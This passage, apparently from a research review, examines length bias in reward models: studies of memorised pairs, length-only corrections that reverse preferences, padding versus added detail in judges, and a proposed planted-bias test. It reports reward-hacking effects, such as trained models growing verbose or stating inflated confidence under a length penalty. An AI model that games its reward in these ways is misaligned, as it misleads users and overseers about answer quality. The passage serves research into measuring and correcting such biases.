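Verhoeven and colleagues did this for two datasets, of about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, and related the results to 84 labelled features of the responses. Length and complexity affected predictions more on held-out pairs than on pairs the models had trained on. The models tended to get unseen pairs right when the chosen response was the more complex one, but had to memorise pairs in which the simpler response was chosen. In one dataset, the most heavily memorised pairs were typically those in which a very short response, sometimes a single word, had won.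 Using a different method, Singhal and colleagues similarly found that most of their reward models' confident mistakes were on pairs in which the longer response had lost.

This shows that the models apply a length-related cue to new pairs, but not that they rely on it too much, because any model that uses a helpful but imperfect cue will do well where the cue works and have to memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues also caution that their results are associations, so the cue could be information rather than length.

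A reward model's reliance on surface features such as verbosity and formatting also changes as it trains. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) strips these features from the chosen response, measures how much the score gap moves, and gives less weight to the pairs where it moves most. The reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 69.0% to 66.4% when these measurements were made only before training, but rose to 73.1% when they continued during training. We therefore can't tell from a pair alone whether it teaches a preference for length.

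### Correcting length and nothing else

If a reward model simply had an unwanted preference for length, removing that preference should leave everything else intact. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports what happened when a model was retrained with a correction that targeted only length. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42% to 72%. On the easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 88% to 46%. The retrained model now had the opposite preference, and its average on RewardBench 2 dropped from 74.0 to 64.6. This was a single run of a deliberately crude baseline, but the size of the reversal suggests that length had been carrying a lot of useful information.

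*Reward Bias Substitution* tests how a length penalty affects the trained language model. It trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and deducts 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| | No deduction | Largest deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

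Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but the stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the deduction had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the deduction caused the change in confidence.

The paper's explanation is that the training pressure moved from length to confidence, which reward models also score highly. A simpler possible explanation is that hedges and reasoning take up words, so any pressure to be brief might remove them, whatever the reward model prefers. Training another copy with the length deduction but no reward model would help distinguish the two. If that copy's confidence rose just as much, the reward model's preference for confidence would not be needed to explain the result.

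To prove that benchmarks can't reliably detect such failures, the paper constructs four cases that have identical benchmark results and differ only in the language model at the start of training. The correction works cleanly in one case, works but strengthens a second bias in another, and does harm in the other two.

Correcting several attributes together has had better results. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a reward model's final weights for the attributes that most affect its scores on a given dataset. Training a Qwen language model against the original reward model raised its average response length from 274 to 331 words, but judged quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Training against the adjusted reward model produced responses that averaged 285 words, with a quality score of 4.53. The adjustment covered more than length, so the improvement can't be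 credited to the length correction.

### Four quantities under one name

Padding and detail both make a response longer, but judges treat them differently. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers. Repeating an answer three times or filling it with broad, unrelated remarks made it lose to the original more often than not. Asking for a more detailed answer made it win more often. These results are for a pairwise judge from 2023, and reward models may differ.

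Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for each relevant fact and subtracts 0.2 for every 100 words. If the longer responses in a dataset have 100 more words and one more relevant fact on average, they score 0.3 higher on average, and length and score are positively correlated. Padding a response with 100 empty words lowers its score by 0.2, while adding a relevant fact that takes 100 words to explain raises it by 0.3. A language model trained on these scores will probably write longer responses, because they can fit more facts, even though the reward model penalises length.

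The language model being trained also affects whether its extra words are worth reading. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that longer responses were slightly better by a separate measure of quality for Qwen models, but worse for Llama models. The paper conjectures that Qwen models use the extra length to add detail, while Llama models fill it with padding.

| Quantity | Measured by | Result |
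|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score | Singhal and colleagues; *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* | Positive, 0.53 to 0.72 |
| Effect of padding | Fein and colleagues; Hu and colleagues, for a judge | Positive for an older reward model, negative for several newer ones and for the judge |
| Effect of added detail | Hu and colleagues, for a judge; Reber and colleagues, mixed with padding | Positive for the judge, small for the reward models |
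| Outcome of optimisation | Singhal and colleagues; *Reward Bias Substitution*; *Rent-Seeking Language Models* | Longer responses unless there is a deduction; the effect on quality varies |

The studies mostly disagree about which quantity to measure, not about the facts. Singhal et al., Reber et al. and Fein et al. also tested different reward models, so their results don't contradict each other. Reber et al. are right that a correlation is poor evidence of a preference for length itself, but the small effects they found for three models don't rule out the penalties that Fein et al. found in others. The third row has the weakest evidence, since neither of its studies isolates the effect of detail on a reward model.

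### A test with a known answer

To settle the matter, researchers could apply every method to the same response pairs and one reward model whose length effect they know. Adding 0.3 to the model's score for every 100 words, as in the planted-bias tests of automated searches, would show whether a language model proposing explanations notices length, but it wouldn't show which method estimates the effect correctly. Because the bonus is added to whatever each method measured before, the estimates from the naive comparison and both kinds of rewriting would all rise by exactly 0.3 per 100 words, and they would still disagree about the length effect the model already had.

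The researchers therefore need to know the whole effect. They could build responses from lists of facts and filler sentences, with a program recording how much of each a response contains. They would then simulate choices between responses using a formula that gives 0.5 for each fact and a fixed amount for every 100 words. They would do this with the fixed amount set to 0, 0.3 and −0.3, and train a separate copy of a reward model on each set of choices. Facts and filler would have to vary independently in the training pairs, or the choices wouldn't determine the two weights. Training may not reproduce the weights exactly, so a program would also insert filler into finished responses and measure how each copy's score changes. Because the program only inserts filler and no rewriter is involved, there are no accidental changes to cancel.

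*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) uses three kinds of added text that would suit this test: irrelevant passages from answers to other prompts, repetition of content already in the response, and relevant new material from other answers to the same prompt. A reward model that favoured length itself would give the response a higher score after each kind of addition.

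In the test pairs, longer responses would also contain more facts, as they usually do in real data. If the naive comparison then showed a length effect for the copy that has none, and double rewriting showed no effect, Reber and colleagues' diagnosis would be correct for this model. If double rewriting gave an estimate of only 0.1 for the copy whose true effect is 0.3, its small estimates for ArmoRM and the others would be much less reassuring. Fein and colleagues' comparison should show gaps in opposite directions for the second and third copies and no gap for the first.

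The last step would be to train a language model against each copy. Even the model trained against the copy with no length effect would probably write longer responses, since facts take words to state. Developers could use that increase to estimate how much longer responses would get under a reward model that gives length no weight.
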